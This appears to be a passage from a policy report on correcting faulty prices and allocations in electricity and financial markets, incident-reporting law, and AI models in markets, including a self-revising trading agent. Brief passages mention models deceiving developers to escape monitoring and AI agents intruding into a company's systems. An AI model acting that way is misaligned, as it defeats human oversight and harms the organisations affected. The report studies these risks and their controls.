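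The decision sent the case back to FERC without awarding the customers any money. FERC must decide whether the second auction's price was unjust and, if so, what to do about it. The court's order took effect on 10 March. FERC's (2026) summaries of its March, May and June meetings list no decision in the case. The capacity year ended in May 2025, so any refund would come from producers that have already delivered what they sold.

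PJM's inflated requirement is a borderline case under the definition of a fault used here. PJM had forecast badly, but its software used the published forecast, as the rules required. MISO's software broke a rule on file. This difference is most of the reason the doctrine favours a correction at MISO and hindered one at PJM, even though both operators bought capacity they did not need.

PJM could have avoided its trouble with a simple tariff clause, in place before the auction, allowing it to revise the requirement when expected bidders stay away. The revision would then have been part of the filed rate. Although an operator cannot foresee every error, it can file a general procedure for correcting those it finds before results become final.

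Even a completed refund can be reversed. FERC ordered several sellers to refund money from sales above a price cap of $1,000 per MWh in the western United States. In 2024 the D.C. Circuit required FERC to apply a stricter test before interfering with such contracts. FERC (2026) applied that test in March and found that Mercuria, bp and Mesquite Power should not have had to pay refunds, so it told the recipients to return the money.

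### The $16 billion dispute in Texas

FERC does not regulate most wholesale electricity prices in Texas, so the dispute over prices during the February 2021 freeze was a matter for the state's commission, legislature and courts. On the first day of blackouts, the price came close to its cap of $9,000 per MWh but soon fell to $1,200, although power was still short. The Public Utility Commission of Texas later blamed the drop on a computer glitch. It ordered ERCOT to manually set the price at the cap to encourage generators to supply as much power as they could.

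The market monitor thought the emergency price should have ended with the rotating blackouts, so it asked the commission to correct 33 hours of prices, from midnight on 18 February to 9 a.m. the next day. The Los Angeles Times reported that the $16 billion in charges at issue exceeded the cost of all power traded in real time in 2020. The correction would have saved consumers about $1.5 billion. That is far less than $16 billion, probably because many companies both bought and sold power or had fixed-price contracts, so much of the money would have moved between companies and partly cancelled out.

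Supporters of repricing feared a chain of bankruptcies. Market participants had left more than $2.5 billion unpaid, Brazos Electric Power Cooperative had filed for bankruptcy, and two retailers had defaulted. The generators' trade association replied that changing prices afterwards would add to the instability and discourage investment. The power company Vistra and two utilities also opposed the change.

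Both sides had a point about reliance. Generators had run plants and bought extremely expensive gas during the freeze, some of them because of the announced price. But ERCOT could have repriced without leaving them with a loss, by covering their proven costs and taking back only the rest, as with plant B in the invented town. That would have meant examining thousands of transactions, including hedges and gas contracts outside ERCOT's market, while several companies were running out of cash.

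In March 2021 the commission refused to change the prices retroactively, and its chairman compared the task to unscrambling an egg. The Texas Senate passed a bill to force a correction, but the House did not. Luminant, a Vistra subsidiary, challenged the commission's original orders, and a state appeals court ruled in 2023 that the commission had exceeded its powers by fixing the price. The Texas Supreme Court reversed in June 2024 and upheld the orders, so the prices stood.

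### Paradex and the return to a snapshot

An exchange that keeps all its accounts in one database can also undo errors by restoring an earlier copy of its records. On 19 January 2026, a fault during maintenance at Paradex, a crypto derivatives exchange, made bitcoin appear worthless. The exchange's software automatically closed customers' positions because their collateral seemed to have lost its value. Paradex then restored its records from a snapshot taken before the maintenance, which brought the positions back.

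Restoring an exchange's records from a snapshot is simpler than correcting thousands of trades one at a time, and it treats all customers alike. It is practical only if the exchange can stop withdrawals. Otherwise, the restored records will still count money that customers have already withdrawn. An exchange should also stop trading before maintenance and take the snapshot after the last valid trade, or the restoration will erase transactions that nobody disputes.

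The exchange also cannot undo what its customers did elsewhere. Suppose a trader holds futures on one bitcoin. The exchange closes the position, and the trader buys a replacement on another exchange for $90,000. When the first exchange restores its snapshot, the original position returns and the trader holds twice the intended amount. If bitcoin falls to $88,000 before the trader notices, the extra position loses $2,000.

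Power grid operators have no equivalent option. They can restore yesterday's database, but the plants have already produced the power and customers have used it.

### Italy's teacher assignments

When software allocates places without prices, there may be no payment to correct. In 2016 Italy's education ministry used a program to transfer teachers between schools across the country. It was supposed to use their preferences and the points they received for things such as length of service and family circumstances. The program assigned many teachers to schools hundreds of kilometres from home, while colleagues with fewer points got places they had asked for.

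Correcting one such mistake can affect people who did nothing wrong. Suppose Anna has 90 points, Bruno 80 and Carla 70, and there is one post each in Rome, Naples and Milan. Anna's first choice is Rome. Bruno also prefers Rome, then Naples, and Carla prefers Naples, then Milan. The correct result sends Anna to Rome, Bruno to Naples and Carla to Milan. If the program loses Anna's preferences and places her last, Bruno gets Rome, Carla gets Naples and Anna gets Milan.

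Only Anna has a worse post than she should, but giving her the right one would force all three teachers to move. By then Bruno may have rented a flat in Rome, and his pupils have started the year with him. The ministry could instead create a second post in Rome for Anna. Nobody else would have to move, but it would cost a salary and leave Milan without a teacher.

Italy made the corrections largely case by case. The ministry offered a conciliation procedure, and labour courts ordered transfers for some teachers who sued. This spared most of the others another move, but it favoured teachers with the time and money to pursue a claim and gave nothing to those who didn't realise they had been wronged.

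Teachers had to know how the program worked to prove an error. In 2017 an administrative court in Rome ordered the ministry to give a teachers' union the source code. Two years later, in a case about a related hiring programme, Italy's highest administrative court ruled that a procedure is defective if nobody can understand how the software assigned the places. An organisation that runs an allocation system should therefore save the inputs, the program version and the order in which the program placed people. It can then use those records to rerun the allocation and identify everyone affected, even if it decides to move only a few of them.

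### Accuracy or finality?

Accurate prices matter for fairness, but also because some companies would look for faults to exploit, instead of reporting them, if they could always keep the money they gained. Results also need to become final quickly because people act on them by signing contracts, paying dividends and running or closing plants. Each of these decisions makes a correction more disruptive, while the amount wrongly paid stays the same, so at some point a correction does more harm than good.

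Correcting old payments also takes a lot of work. *FERC Rules 8 Years of MISO Resettlements Unnecessary* (Cook, 2020) reports that FERC did not require MISO to recalculate disputed payments going back to early 2009. Over such a period, companies may have merged or closed, and those that remain may no longer have the customers who originally paid.

But a short deadline gives a trader who spots a profitable error in New York a reason not to mention it until the correction period ends. The operator's own staff may also be tempted to stay silent, since an error they find on the fifth day usually needs no repricing. NYISO's duty to report late discoveries reduces this temptation but doesn't return anyone's money. A better rule would keep the deadline but suspend it for any party that knew about the error and concealed it, since that party did not rely on the result in good faith.

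Potomac Economics has proposed limiting repricing by geography instead of time. After the line-relief error of autumn 2025, it recommended that MISO reprice only local errors, arguing that changing prices across the whole market damages the market's integrity. In the worst hour, importers had sent MISO more power in response to high prices, and the correction lowered those prices after the power had arrived. Importers may hesitate to respond the next time prices rise, possibly during a real shortage.

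The proposal would protect importers, but it would correct an error in one town while letting one that overcharged customers in 15 states stand, because too many people had acted on it. Operators could protect importers more directly by guaranteeing that anyone who delivered power on the operator's instructions, or imported it in response to a published price, will at least recover their costs, as with plant B. The guarantee would cost far less than leaving all buyers to pay the wrong price.

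Sellers' warnings about investment deserve some scepticism for the same reason. In the northern part of MISO, the adjustment took $207.40 per MW per day from sellers with surplus capacity. If they expected a correction of that size in one auction out of 20, corrections would cost them an average of $10.37 per MW per day, or 1.6 percent of the original price. They would not have had that money if the software had followed the rules, and corrections can also help them when an error makes prices too low. The damage is more serious for owners who spent money between the auction and the announcement, for instance to keep an old plant open for another year. An operator can limit this damage by announcing a suspected error immediately, before it knows the size, so that people stop relying on the price.

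## Who must be told of an incident, and how soon?

An early announcement protects people who would otherwise act on a wrong price, but it can embarrass the operator and invite claims. Regulators have therefore made some reports compulsory. The rules differ on who must report, which incidents they must report and which event starts the reporting period.

### The main duties compared

Regulation SCI (Systems Compliance and Integrity) covers US securities exchanges. Its full text is in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal rules, as *Regulation SCI* (2014). The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, exchanges and investment firms since January 2025. US grid operators' own tariffs require them to announce doubtful prices, and they can also voluntarily report possible violations to FERC. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act covers serious incidents involving high-risk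 AI systems.

| | Who reports, and to whom | Trigger | Deadlines | Contents | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation SCI | Exchanges, clearing agencies and some other venues, to the SEC and their members | A responsible manager has reason to conclude that an event occurred | SEC: at once, in writing within 24 hours, interim report within 30 days if the case is still open, final report 5 business days after it closes. Members: promptly | Systems and participants affected, market impact, repairs, estimated losses | None required |
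| DORA | Financial firms, to their national supervisor and affected clients | The firm classifies an IT incident as major | 4 hours after classification and normally 24 hours after awareness, second report 72 hours later, final report within another month | Effects, cause, cost, recovery | Anonymous yearly totals |
| New York grid tariff | NYISO, to market participants | A price may be wrong | Real-time prices: notice by 17:00 the next day, correction within three more days | Prices under review | Yes |
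| Self-report to FERC | Grid operators and companies, to FERC's enforcement staff | The company finds a possible violation and decides to report it | None | Events, effects, remedy | Anonymous examples |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems, to a national authority | A likely link between the system and a serious incident | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | System, harm, suspected cause | None required |

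DORA covers trading firms, but Regulation SCI does not cover brokers. Knight Capital would therefore have had no duty under Regulation SCI to report its malfunctioning order router. The SEC proposed adding large brokers in 2023 but withdrew the proposal in 2025.

### What starts the clock

Regulation SCI applies to disruptions, intrusions and "systems compliance issues". A systems compliance issue occurs when a system breaks securities law or the exchange's own rules, which is close to the definition of a fault used here. An exchange therefore has to report auction software that runs smoothly but breaks the auction rules.

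The time limit for reporting starts when the senior manager responsible for the system, or someone the manager has designated, has a "reasonable basis to conclude" that an event has occurred. A first wrong result or an employee's concern is not enough. An exchange could delay reporting by keeping problems from its managers, so the regulation also requires written procedures for informing them quickly.

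The first notice to the SEC can be a phone call, because eCFR's *Electronic filing and submission* exempts it from the official form. The written notice a day later can leave out anything the exchange does not yet know. The exchange usually has to notify only members who may have been affected. But it must notify all members if the event affected the opening, reopening or closing of trading on a share's main exchange, unless the effect was trivial.

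The exchange itself judges whether an event's effect was trivial. It keeps a record of each trivial event and sends the SEC a quarterly summary, which must cover disruptions and intrusions but need not cover compliance issues. If an exchange decides that some wrong auction results had only a trivial effect, the SEC may never learn of them unless it inspects the records.

Vedder Price's *SEC Settles Charges Against Exchange for Alleged Failure to Inform SEC* describes an exchange that classed an intrusion as trivial and left it for the quarterly report. SEC staff learned of the intrusion in April 2021, when they contacted the exchange while looking into similar weaknesses elsewhere. The SEC found that the exchange should have reported the intrusion at once, because it had not yet judged the effect trivial when it identified the intrusion. An exchange that is still unsure of the effect must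 therefore report the intrusion before it finishes its assessment.

DORA gives firms time to assess an incident before they report it. An incident is major if it affects critical services and crosses at least two thresholds, such as 10 percent of clients, €100,000 in costs or effects in two EU countries. Some intrusions count as major even if they don't cross these thresholds. A software bug that produces wrong prices can qualify because it damages the integrity of data. The 24-hour limit discourages firms from delaying the classification, but a firm that first recognises an incident as major on the third day still has four hours from then to report it.

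NYISO's deadline for correcting a price runs from the price, so a wrong real-time price found a week later normally stands. Under Regulation SCI, a stock exchange that discovers an incident late must still send the SEC the full series of reports. NYISO's rule determines who keeps the money and Regulation SCI keeps the SEC informed, so a market could usefully have both kinds of rule.

FERC sets no deadline for self-reports, but its penalty policy favours companies that come forward promptly.

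### Does the AI Act cover market software?

Article 73 almost certainly does not apply to trading. It covers only high-risk systems, which are AI in certain regulated products and AI for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III. That list includes credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance for individuals, but not trading or running an exchange, and the potential to lose a great deal of money does not by itself make an AI agent high-risk.

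Electricity is a closer case, because the list includes AI meant as a safety component in the supply of power. The Act's preamble describes such components as protecting infrastructure or people but not being needed for the infrastructure to work. An AI tool that warns of overloaded lines might qualify, but a clearing engine probably would not, because the market cannot run without it. Many clearing engines may not count as AI at all, because the preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people.

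Allocation systems are more likely to fall under the Act, whose list of high-risk uses includes AI that assigns people to schools or makes decisions about the terms of their employment. A learned model doing the job of Italy's teacher-transfer program would probably be high-risk, but a conventional program with the same bug would not.

The incident must also be serious. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) sets out the Act's definition and deadlines. Providers have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death, and 15 days for other serious incidents, such as serious harm to property or a breach of fundamental rights. A wrong electricity price that the operator corrects the next day is hardly irreversible, and it is debatable whether a purely financial loss counts as harm to property.

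The EU has also postponed the duties for high-risk systems. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 73 will have little effect on markets before then, and perhaps not much afterwards.

### State laws on frontier models

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, to report "critical safety incidents". According to Sidhu and colleagues, the term covers physical harm after someone steals or alters a model, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a loss of control that causes death or injury. It also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, even if nobody has been hurt. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent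 danger. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and allows 72 hours.

Neither law applies to a trading firm that uses such a model but did not develop it. If the firm's AI agent misread an instruction and lost $500 million in a morning, the firm would have nothing to report under either law. The developer probably wouldn't either, because California's definition of catastrophic risk requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, and covers only certain conduct, such as a cyberattack. The developer may not know about the loss, since the firm holds the records of the agent's orders.

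The firm could tell the developer voluntarily, if it can find the right channel. Sidhu and colleagues compared the published safety policies of 11 AI developers and found that six clearly described a way for outsiders to report problems. The other five may have channels that their policies do not mention.

### One wrong price on several timetables

Suppose auction software issues wrong prices at 09:00 on a Monday. Staff notice at 10:30 and stop the auctions at 10:45. At 11:00 the responsible manager concludes that the software broke the rules. The investigation closes on a Friday, 32 days after the fault.

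The table shows what would follow if this happened at a US stock exchange, at an EU exchange or in New York's real-time electricity market. In this example, the EU exchange classifies the incident as major at 14:00, and every organisation waits until the last permitted moment.

| Latest time | Who learns | What they learn | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, soon after 10:30 | EU exchange's affected clients | That there is an incident, and what the exchange is doing about it | DORA |
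| Monday 11:00 | SEC | That an event has occurred | Regulation SCI |
| Monday, soon after 11:00 | US exchange's members | Which system failed, with a short description | Regulation SCI |
| Monday 18:00 | EU supervisor | First account of the incident | DORA |
| Tuesday 11:00 | SEC | Written description and current assessment | Regulation SCI |
| Tuesday 17:00 | New York participants | Which prices are under review | Grid tariff |
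| Thursday 18:00 | EU supervisor | Fuller account of effects and recovery | DORA |
| Friday | New York participants | Corrected prices | Grid tariff |
| Day 30 | SEC | Interim report | Regulation SCI |
| About day 33 | EU supervisor | Root cause and cost | DORA |
| Day 39 | SEC | Final report with estimated losses | Regulation SCI |

None of these rules helps anyone between 09:00 and 10:30. A trader who bought shares at a wrong price at 09:05 would normally have to request a cancellation by 09:35, 55 minutes before the exchange's staff notice anything. After that, the trader would depend on the exchange to act on its own initiative. Only faster detection would change this, because the reporting deadlines all start too late for shortening them to help.

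Participants and regulators also need different information. In the first hour, a trader needs to know which prices to distrust, even if nobody can explain the cause yet. The regulator can wait for the cause but needs enough detail to judge whether other exchanges have the same problem. Regulation SCI serves both reasonably well by separating the short notice to members from the long report to the SEC. In New York's market, participants might not hear of a problem until late on Tuesday afternoon, after acting on the wrong prices for more than a day.

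The AI Act's reporting deadlines suit product safety better than live markets. If the software were a high-risk AI system and the incident were serious enough, a 15-day reporting limit would expire on the Tuesday of the third week, 11 days after New York's participants would have received corrected prices.

The stock exchanges' reporting timetables don't guarantee that the general public will be told of an incident. Exchanges file their reports on the SEC's *Form SCI*, which includes a standard request for confidential treatment. When NYSE missed its opening auctions in January 2023, traders knew the same day, but the SEC didn't publish its detailed account until more than three years later, along with the penalty.

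### Twenty trading errors and four databases

Several public databases collect AI incidents, mainly from news reports and submissions by volunteers. Gupta, Papyshev and Kwok (2025), in *Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble*, searched regulators' websites for cases since 2010 and found 20 algorithmic trading errors that they attributed to AI-driven systems. They found none of these in the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC, AVID or Where in the World is AI?

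It is plausible that the databases lack these cases, since financial firms usually report failures to regulators in confidence. The claim that AI caused them is much weaker. The paper does not list the 20 cases or give a test for deciding whether AI caused an error. Its categories of AI system include high-frequency trading, arbitrage and "smart order routing", all of which a firm can carry out with fixed rules. Knight's router would count as smart order routing, although Knight's loss came from old conventional code and a badly managed installation. If most of the 20 cases resemble Knight's, they don't belong in the databases. The gap would still matter, but it would be a gap in public records of trading errors in general.

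The paper is similarly imprecise about the fall in Japanese and US shares on 5 August 2024. Its abstract cites the International Monetary Fund (IMF) as linking the fall to algorithmic trading, but the main text reports only that an IMF official suggested AI-driven strategies may have influenced it.

Gupta and colleagues propose a partly public international database that only regulators could add to. An incident would qualify if AI-driven trades moved a price by more than 5 percent, or if volume differed by more than 20 percent from its 30-day average. Each record would have 15 fields, including the type of asset, the region, the AI's share of buying and selling, and whether a person was supervising. Records would give amounts as percentages and omit dates and times, so that readers could not identify the firm involved.

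Leaving out the times protects firms, but it removes much of the database's value. Nobody could calculate how long a fault lasted or how quickly staff found it. Three records from Tokyo, London and New York might describe one chain of events on a single morning or three unrelated errors years apart. The system-wide monitoring the researchers have in mind requires telling these apart. Releasing complete records after, say, a year would be a better compromise. The information would be too old to trade on, though some firms would still be recognisable.

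The proposal would also not cover most of the faults described so far. It would exclude all 14 in the earlier comparison because they arose in an operator's systems, not in a participant's trading.

To test the design, Gupta and colleagues used a generative model to create 2,999 artificial records based on the 20 cases. They found that the type of AI system mattered more than the region and concluded that risks spread evenly across the world. But the artificial records contain no more evidence about real markets than the 20 cases they came from. The statistical model explained only 3 percent of the variation, and finding no clear difference between regions does not prove that there is none. The exercise shows only that software can analyse records in this format.

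### What is one incident?

Any reporting system must define where an incident begins and ends. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, a workshop paper of July 2026, lists this among its unsolved questions. Definitions differ on whether a near miss counts, and they leave open whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. MISO's capacity error affected eight auctions, so a database might record it as one incident or eight, and the annual incident count would depend on that choice.

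Sidhu and colleagues note that the European Commission's reporting template has fields for a start date, an end date and a date of detection but doesn't define them. The end date could mean when the harm stopped or when engineers fixed the system. In the Texas reserve fault of August 2024, the wrong prices ended within two minutes, but ERCOT removed the defect eight days later, and either date would be a defensible answer. Separate fields for first effect, detection, containment and repair would avoid the problem.

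The paper recommends short first reports limited to what a firm can reasonably know, with follow-ups linked by a common number. Firms would mark each answer as known, estimated or unknown. This would suit markets well, because early explanations are often wrong. NYSE at first told the SEC that a client's quotes had caused the trading pauses. If the form had made NYSE label this as an estimate, it and the SEC might have kept looking for another cause.

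Reports from people outside the system's own monitoring also matter. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents. In markets, participants and neighbouring operators have also found faults.

### Reporting without the power to stop

Informing an authority does little good during an incident if the authority cannot act. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) examined 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI and found that only seven contain a binding requirement about stopping a system or service. SB 53 and the RAISE Act are not among the seven. Both require developers to report a model that deceives them to escape monitoring, but neither lets anyone order that the model be interrupted. Vietnam's AI law requires developers and providers to notify the authority after a serious incident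 and to fix, suspend or recall the system. The authority can also require a suspension itself.

Perez also used two language models to classify 1,213 incidents of AI harm. In about 80 percent of them, nobody stopped the system. Of the 632 cases in which a stop was possible but did not happen, 506 lacked the legal authority for one. For AI agents and physical harm, the technical means were more often missing. Perez acknowledges that the overall figure depends partly on the choice to count harmful content, such as deepfakes, as a legal gap.

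Financial markets are better off in this respect because the SEC can suspend trading in a share, exchanges can halt their own markets, and brokers can cut off a customer's program. Perez's survey does not count these powers because it leaves out laws for older activities that now use AI. The powers may still be hard to use if the people who see the harm don't know which system caused it. In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Its staff stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

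The order in which people hear of an incident can therefore matter. Under Article 26 of the AI Act, an organisation that uses a high-risk system and identifies a serious incident must tell the provider first and then the authority. The provider knows the system best and may be able to fix it quickly. But suppose three exchanges use auction software from the same provider, and one of them finds a defect. The provider might prefer to repair it quietly before the other two hear about it, while their auctions keep producing wrong prices. If the exchange told the provider and the authority at the same time, the authority could warn the others immediately. However, the authority would also receive more false alarms, because the provider could no longer filter them out.

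### Duplicate reports

Firms object that they have to describe the same incident to several authorities while they are still trying to fix it. If the hypothetical fault occurred in both the US and EU markets of an exchange group, the group would have to report to two regulators on the first day, each with its own form.

In April 2025, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from the major economies, published a common format for such reports, the Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE). It defines standard fields for operational incidents, including cyberattacks, so a firm could write one description and reuse it. Authorities can decide whether to adopt FIRE, and each keeps its own triggers and deadlines, so the format does not reduce the number of reports a firm must file.

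Lawmakers can also remove overlapping reporting duties. For the listed uses, the AI Act requires a provider to report only breaches of fundamental rights if another EU law already imposes equivalent reporting duties on it.

Broader reporting duties would add to the burden. Sidhu and colleagues describe a debate over whether reporting should cover every incident and near miss. Such reporting might reveal harms that look trivial one at a time. In 2025, however, NYISO staff reserved about 15 hours of prices for review for every hour they corrected, so if each reserved hour required a formal report to a regulator, most reports would concern prices that were right. A monthly table of near misses would provide much of the same information with far less work.

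### Confidentiality

Gupta and colleagues write that regulators keep reports secret because publication could unsettle the market, expose a firm's methods or help other traders exploit the firm. The last danger is real while the firm's faulty program is still running or the firm is still selling unwanted positions. For example, a public list of Knight's unwanted shares would have shown other traders what it had to sell.

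This is a good reason to delay disclosure but a poor reason to withhold it permanently, because the danger passes once the firm has closed its positions. ERCOT publishes the cause, and often the size, of individual pricing errors, usually within days or weeks. Because it has no trading strategy to protect, its example applies more to other market operators than to trading firms. An exchange's auction rules are already public, so once the defect is fixed, the exchange has little reason to hide how its software broke them.

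### Fear of liability

A report can also be used as evidence against the firm that wrote it. The final report required by Regulation SCI must estimate participants' total losses, which would be useful to anyone suing the exchange. Confidential treatment reduces this risk, and the regulation shields individual employees who reasonably carried out their duties under the exchange's procedures.

A firm that considers only its own costs will report a fault if R < p × F, where R is the cost of reporting, F is the cost if the regulator later discovers that the firm hid the fault, and p is the chance of that discovery. Suppose reporting would cost $2 million. After a crash that everyone saw, p is close to 1, so the firm will report if F is slightly above $2 million. If the system instead produced a wrong but plausible number, and the chance of discovery is 5 percent, F must exceed $40 million. Penalties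 alone therefore work worst for the faults that are hardest to see, and it may be easier to reduce R than to raise F.

The US aviation reporting system lets pilots and controllers describe mistakes without fear of discipline, except in cases of gross negligence. Gupta and colleagues credit it with contributing to a 95 percent fall in deaths on commercial flights over two decades, although aircraft and training also improved. Markets can only partly copy this method, because a report of a wrong price often reveals that some participants owe money to others. A regulator can waive the penalty for an error that is reported honestly and promptly, but if it also waived the repayment, the people overcharged would bear the cost.

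## What changes when the system is a learned model or an AI agent?

Most of the software in the cases so far follows rules that people wrote, so an investigator can compare what it did with what it should have done. A learned model learns its behaviour from past data, and nobody writes down the correct output for every input. Order limits and kill switches still work, but exact checks, reruns and software rollback are less reliable.

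### How trading firms use AI

The Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), an industry body, drafts standards for wholesale markets, where banks and other large firms trade. Its *AI in Trading* (2026) draws on discussions with practitioners at member firms and reports that AI is mostly used in small modules of larger trading systems. A typical module forecasts prices or trading volumes. An algorithm that spreads a large order over the day might use these forecasts, while conventional code splits the order and sends out the pieces. Some firms use AI closer to the market, for example to choose the exchange for each order. In one of FMSB's illustrations, a language model turns news and analysts' reports into a signal for other programs. The model is too slow for a more direct role, so there are several steps between its output and any trade.

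According to FMSB, none of these systems trades with full autonomy. Traders supervise them and can intervene, and separate non-AI software checks each order against limits on price, size and position before it reaches the market. Electronic trading is too fast for a person to approve each order.

FMSB's account covers only wholesale markets and gives no count of firms or trades. Its members also have an interest in showing that existing controls are adequate. Researchers have given AI more freedom in experiments. *AllPath* (Zhang, 2026) cites four 2025 benchmarks that feed live market data to AI agents and let them trade without human involvement. In nearly all research of this kind, the trades have no consequences once the run ends. The benchmarks therefore show that people can build autonomous trading agents, but not that firms let them trade real money.

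### MISO's learned reserve requirement

Learned models are easier to observe in electricity markets, because grid operators publish more about their systems than trading firms do. MISO's engine buys energy and reserves together (MISO, 2024). One of these reserves, short-term reserve, is capacity that plants can deliver within 30 minutes. It covers surprises that develop over the next half-hour to three hours. A machine learning model helps set how much short-term reserve the engine buys.

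*MISO Uncertainty Management* (Wang, 2024) describes how MISO combines the possible errors in its forecasts of demand, wind, solar, plant failures and trade with neighbours into a single quantity called net uncertainty. A model predicts whether the next day's net uncertainty will be high, medium or low, and MISO buys more reserve when the risk is higher. The prediction also sets the threshold for spare capacity that staff use to check whether enough plants will be running the next day.

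In January 2024, the model correctly flagged high risk before a winter storm, based on past days with similar weather. Its setting added 900 MW of reserve, enough to cover an expected 99 percent of surprises. Staff remembered severe trouble from two earlier storms, so they raised the addition to 1,600 MW, enough to cover 99.7 percent.

By September 2025 the model was choosing each region's requirements automatically, according to Utility Analytics Institute's *Uncertainty-Driven Short-Term Reserve Requirements at MISO* (2025), a notice for a talk on 17 September. On 25 September, MISO ran short of contingency reserve, the capacity it holds in case a large plant or line suddenly fails. The shortage lasted 40 minutes, and prices averaged $3,150 per MWh.

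The independent monitor, Potomac Economics, then tested whether a larger requirement would have helped. It reran the programs that start and dispatch plants, but set a floor under the learned requirement equal to the short-term reserve needed to rebuild the contingency reserve after the largest single failure. With this floor, the program that starts plants would have recommended more than 1,200 MW of additional capacity. Milton reports that this would have about halved the length and severity of the shortage pricing. Prices would also have risen earlier, and the improvement would have been larger if importers had responded. Potomac recommended that MISO adopt a permanent floor.

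The simulation covers only one afternoon, and the people who ran it already knew that a shortage had occurred. It cannot show what the floor would cost on all the days without a shortage. That cost may be modest, because short-term reserve averaged only $0.24 per MWh that autumn, although buying more would raise the price. Regardless of the simulation's result, the floor limits the damage from a bad prediction, even if nobody understands why the model made it.

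MISO's own figures support the case for a floor. Its *Operations Report* (2025), which MISO presented to a board committee on 9 December, gives the risk model's accuracy from 1 September to 23 November as 92 percent overall, but zero on the six days that turned out to be high-risk. If the score only distinguishes high-risk days from others, a rule that never predicted high risk would have been right on 78 of the 84 days, or 93 percent, slightly better than the model. MISO does not say whether 25 September was one of the six high-risk days.

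Six days is a small sample, but it is still informative. If the model detected each high-risk day independently with a probability of one half, the chance of missing all six would be only 1 in 64.

RTO Insider's *MISO Usage, Outages Up in Fall 2025* (2026) reported that MISO thought the predictor needed improvement. In the December report, MISO planned to base the requirement on predictions for each hour instead of the day's peak hour, and to use more robust inputs. This could matter a great deal because most of that autumn's reserve shortages came between 5 and 7 p.m., as solar output fell. The plan had no floor, but it came five weeks before Potomac's presentation, so it was not a response to the recommendation. Campbell's *Operationalizing Uncertainty* lists a move from the peak hour to all hours among MISO's changes.

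MISO is also extending the method to other reserves. Ghesmati, Tsai and Wang (2026), who all work for MISO, credit the method in *Dynamic Reserve* with more efficient use of plants and better reliability. That claim is hard to reconcile with the autumn's results on high-risk days. One of the next products is regulation, which covers changes over four seconds to five minutes (Ross, *Regulation Reserve Forecasting at MISO*). Staff have much less time to compensate for a bad prediction at that speed, so a floor would be even more useful there.

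### AllPath, a trading agent that revises its own rules

MISO's model supplies one number to a conventional engine. AllPath goes further by using language models to change its own trading rules. This personal trading agent has traded simulated money at live market prices since August 2026. Zhang, who built and operates it, reports on its first seven and a half weeks.

Each AllPath strategy is a file that contains the reason for holding a share and rules such as "sell everything below $170". Conventional code compares the rules with market prices every 15 to 60 minutes and can place orders. Language models converse with the operator and review the day's trades each night. The nightly review session may propose changes to the strategies, but it has no tool for placing orders.

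Code accepts an agent's proposed change to the strategy file only if the file has not changed since the agent read it and the proposal raises the version number. The proposal also cannot change whether the strategy is active or whether it may trade without approval, so the agent cannot give itself more authority. A separate gate limits the value of each order and the number of trades per day. The value limit does not apply to closing an option position, because closing reduces risk.

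From 11 to 27 August, the operator had to approve every change from the nightly review. The agent made six proposals, and the operator accepted four. The two rejected proposals were to buy semiconductor shares after their price had risen, but the operator expected the price to fall again. Both had passed all the automatic checks, since a check on file versions cannot settle a disagreement about the market.

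One of the accepted proposals corrected a real fault. A strategy expressed its target as 0.2, meaning 20 percent of the portfolio, but its rules for buying more applied whenever the share's weight was below 12. That set the limit at 1,200 percent, so it would never have stopped a purchase. The agent found the mismatch and corrected the units. AI can thus help find plausible-looking faults that people overlook for years.

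From the evening of 27 August to 2 October, the review's changes took effect without approval, usually within two minutes. The agent made 56 changes and the gates rejected none. The operator later removed 11 of the 19 rules the agent had added, after a median of eight days. Some removals may have been part of a wider reorganisation, as Zhang notes, so they do not prove that the rules were bad. But if the rules were bad, the agent could have traded on them for a week before anyone intervened. AllPath also had a safeguard that would restore the approval requirement after a large enough loss. Losses never reached that level, so the safeguard has not yet been tested in practice.

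Human approval was slow as well. In the first period the operator took a median of 8.8 hours to decide on a change, and one decision took more than three days because of a weekend. Delays also hurt orders that needed approval. One rule called for a sale above $1,050, but the price was $1,038 by the time the order went through.

### AllPath's 20 defects and incidents

Zhang lists 20 defects and incidents. An independent reviewer found 13 of them before the code went into service, and six appeared in operation. The remaining one was a design decision to ban the agent from changing its own authority.

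| Incident in operation | Found by |
|---|---|
| All four live strategies had "draft" status, so nothing monitored them | Operator |
| A pasted email password contained hidden characters | Operator |
| The system recorded orders as submitted although the broker had issued no order number | Operator |
| A missing software component prevented the closing of option positions for 2.5 hours | Code |
| A price feed supplied an invalid closing price | Code |
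| A language model's analysis was unreadable | Code |

Only the last of these came from a language model. The others are ordinary software faults, and several resemble those at exchanges and grid operators. The draft strategies had no working stop-losses for days, though every page displayed them normally. NYSE's screens similarly showed securities as "open" when their auctions had not taken place. The missing component left AllPath holding options for 2.5 hours after it had sold the related shares. A kill switch can also leave a position half-finished in this way.

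Some of AllPath's rules work only once, and the false order records caused five of them to count as used although no trade had taken place. No gate caught this, and the operator discovered it by reading the journal.

In another case, AllPath displayed an order's submission time as the time of the trade. The order was submitted at 16:27 on a Monday, after the market had closed, and the trade took place at 9:34 the next morning. For 17 hours, the operator was wrong about what the account held. A person or agent who wrongly believes an order has been filled may sell shares the account does not yet own, or fail to cancel the order in time. AllPath now labels the two times separately.

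Zhang's two lists of incidents differ on who found this one. In the shorter list, the operator found it in operation, while in the full catalogue the reviewer found it and the first fix was incomplete. Both accounts may be true. If the incident counts as found in operation, the split is seven and twelve instead of six and thirteen.

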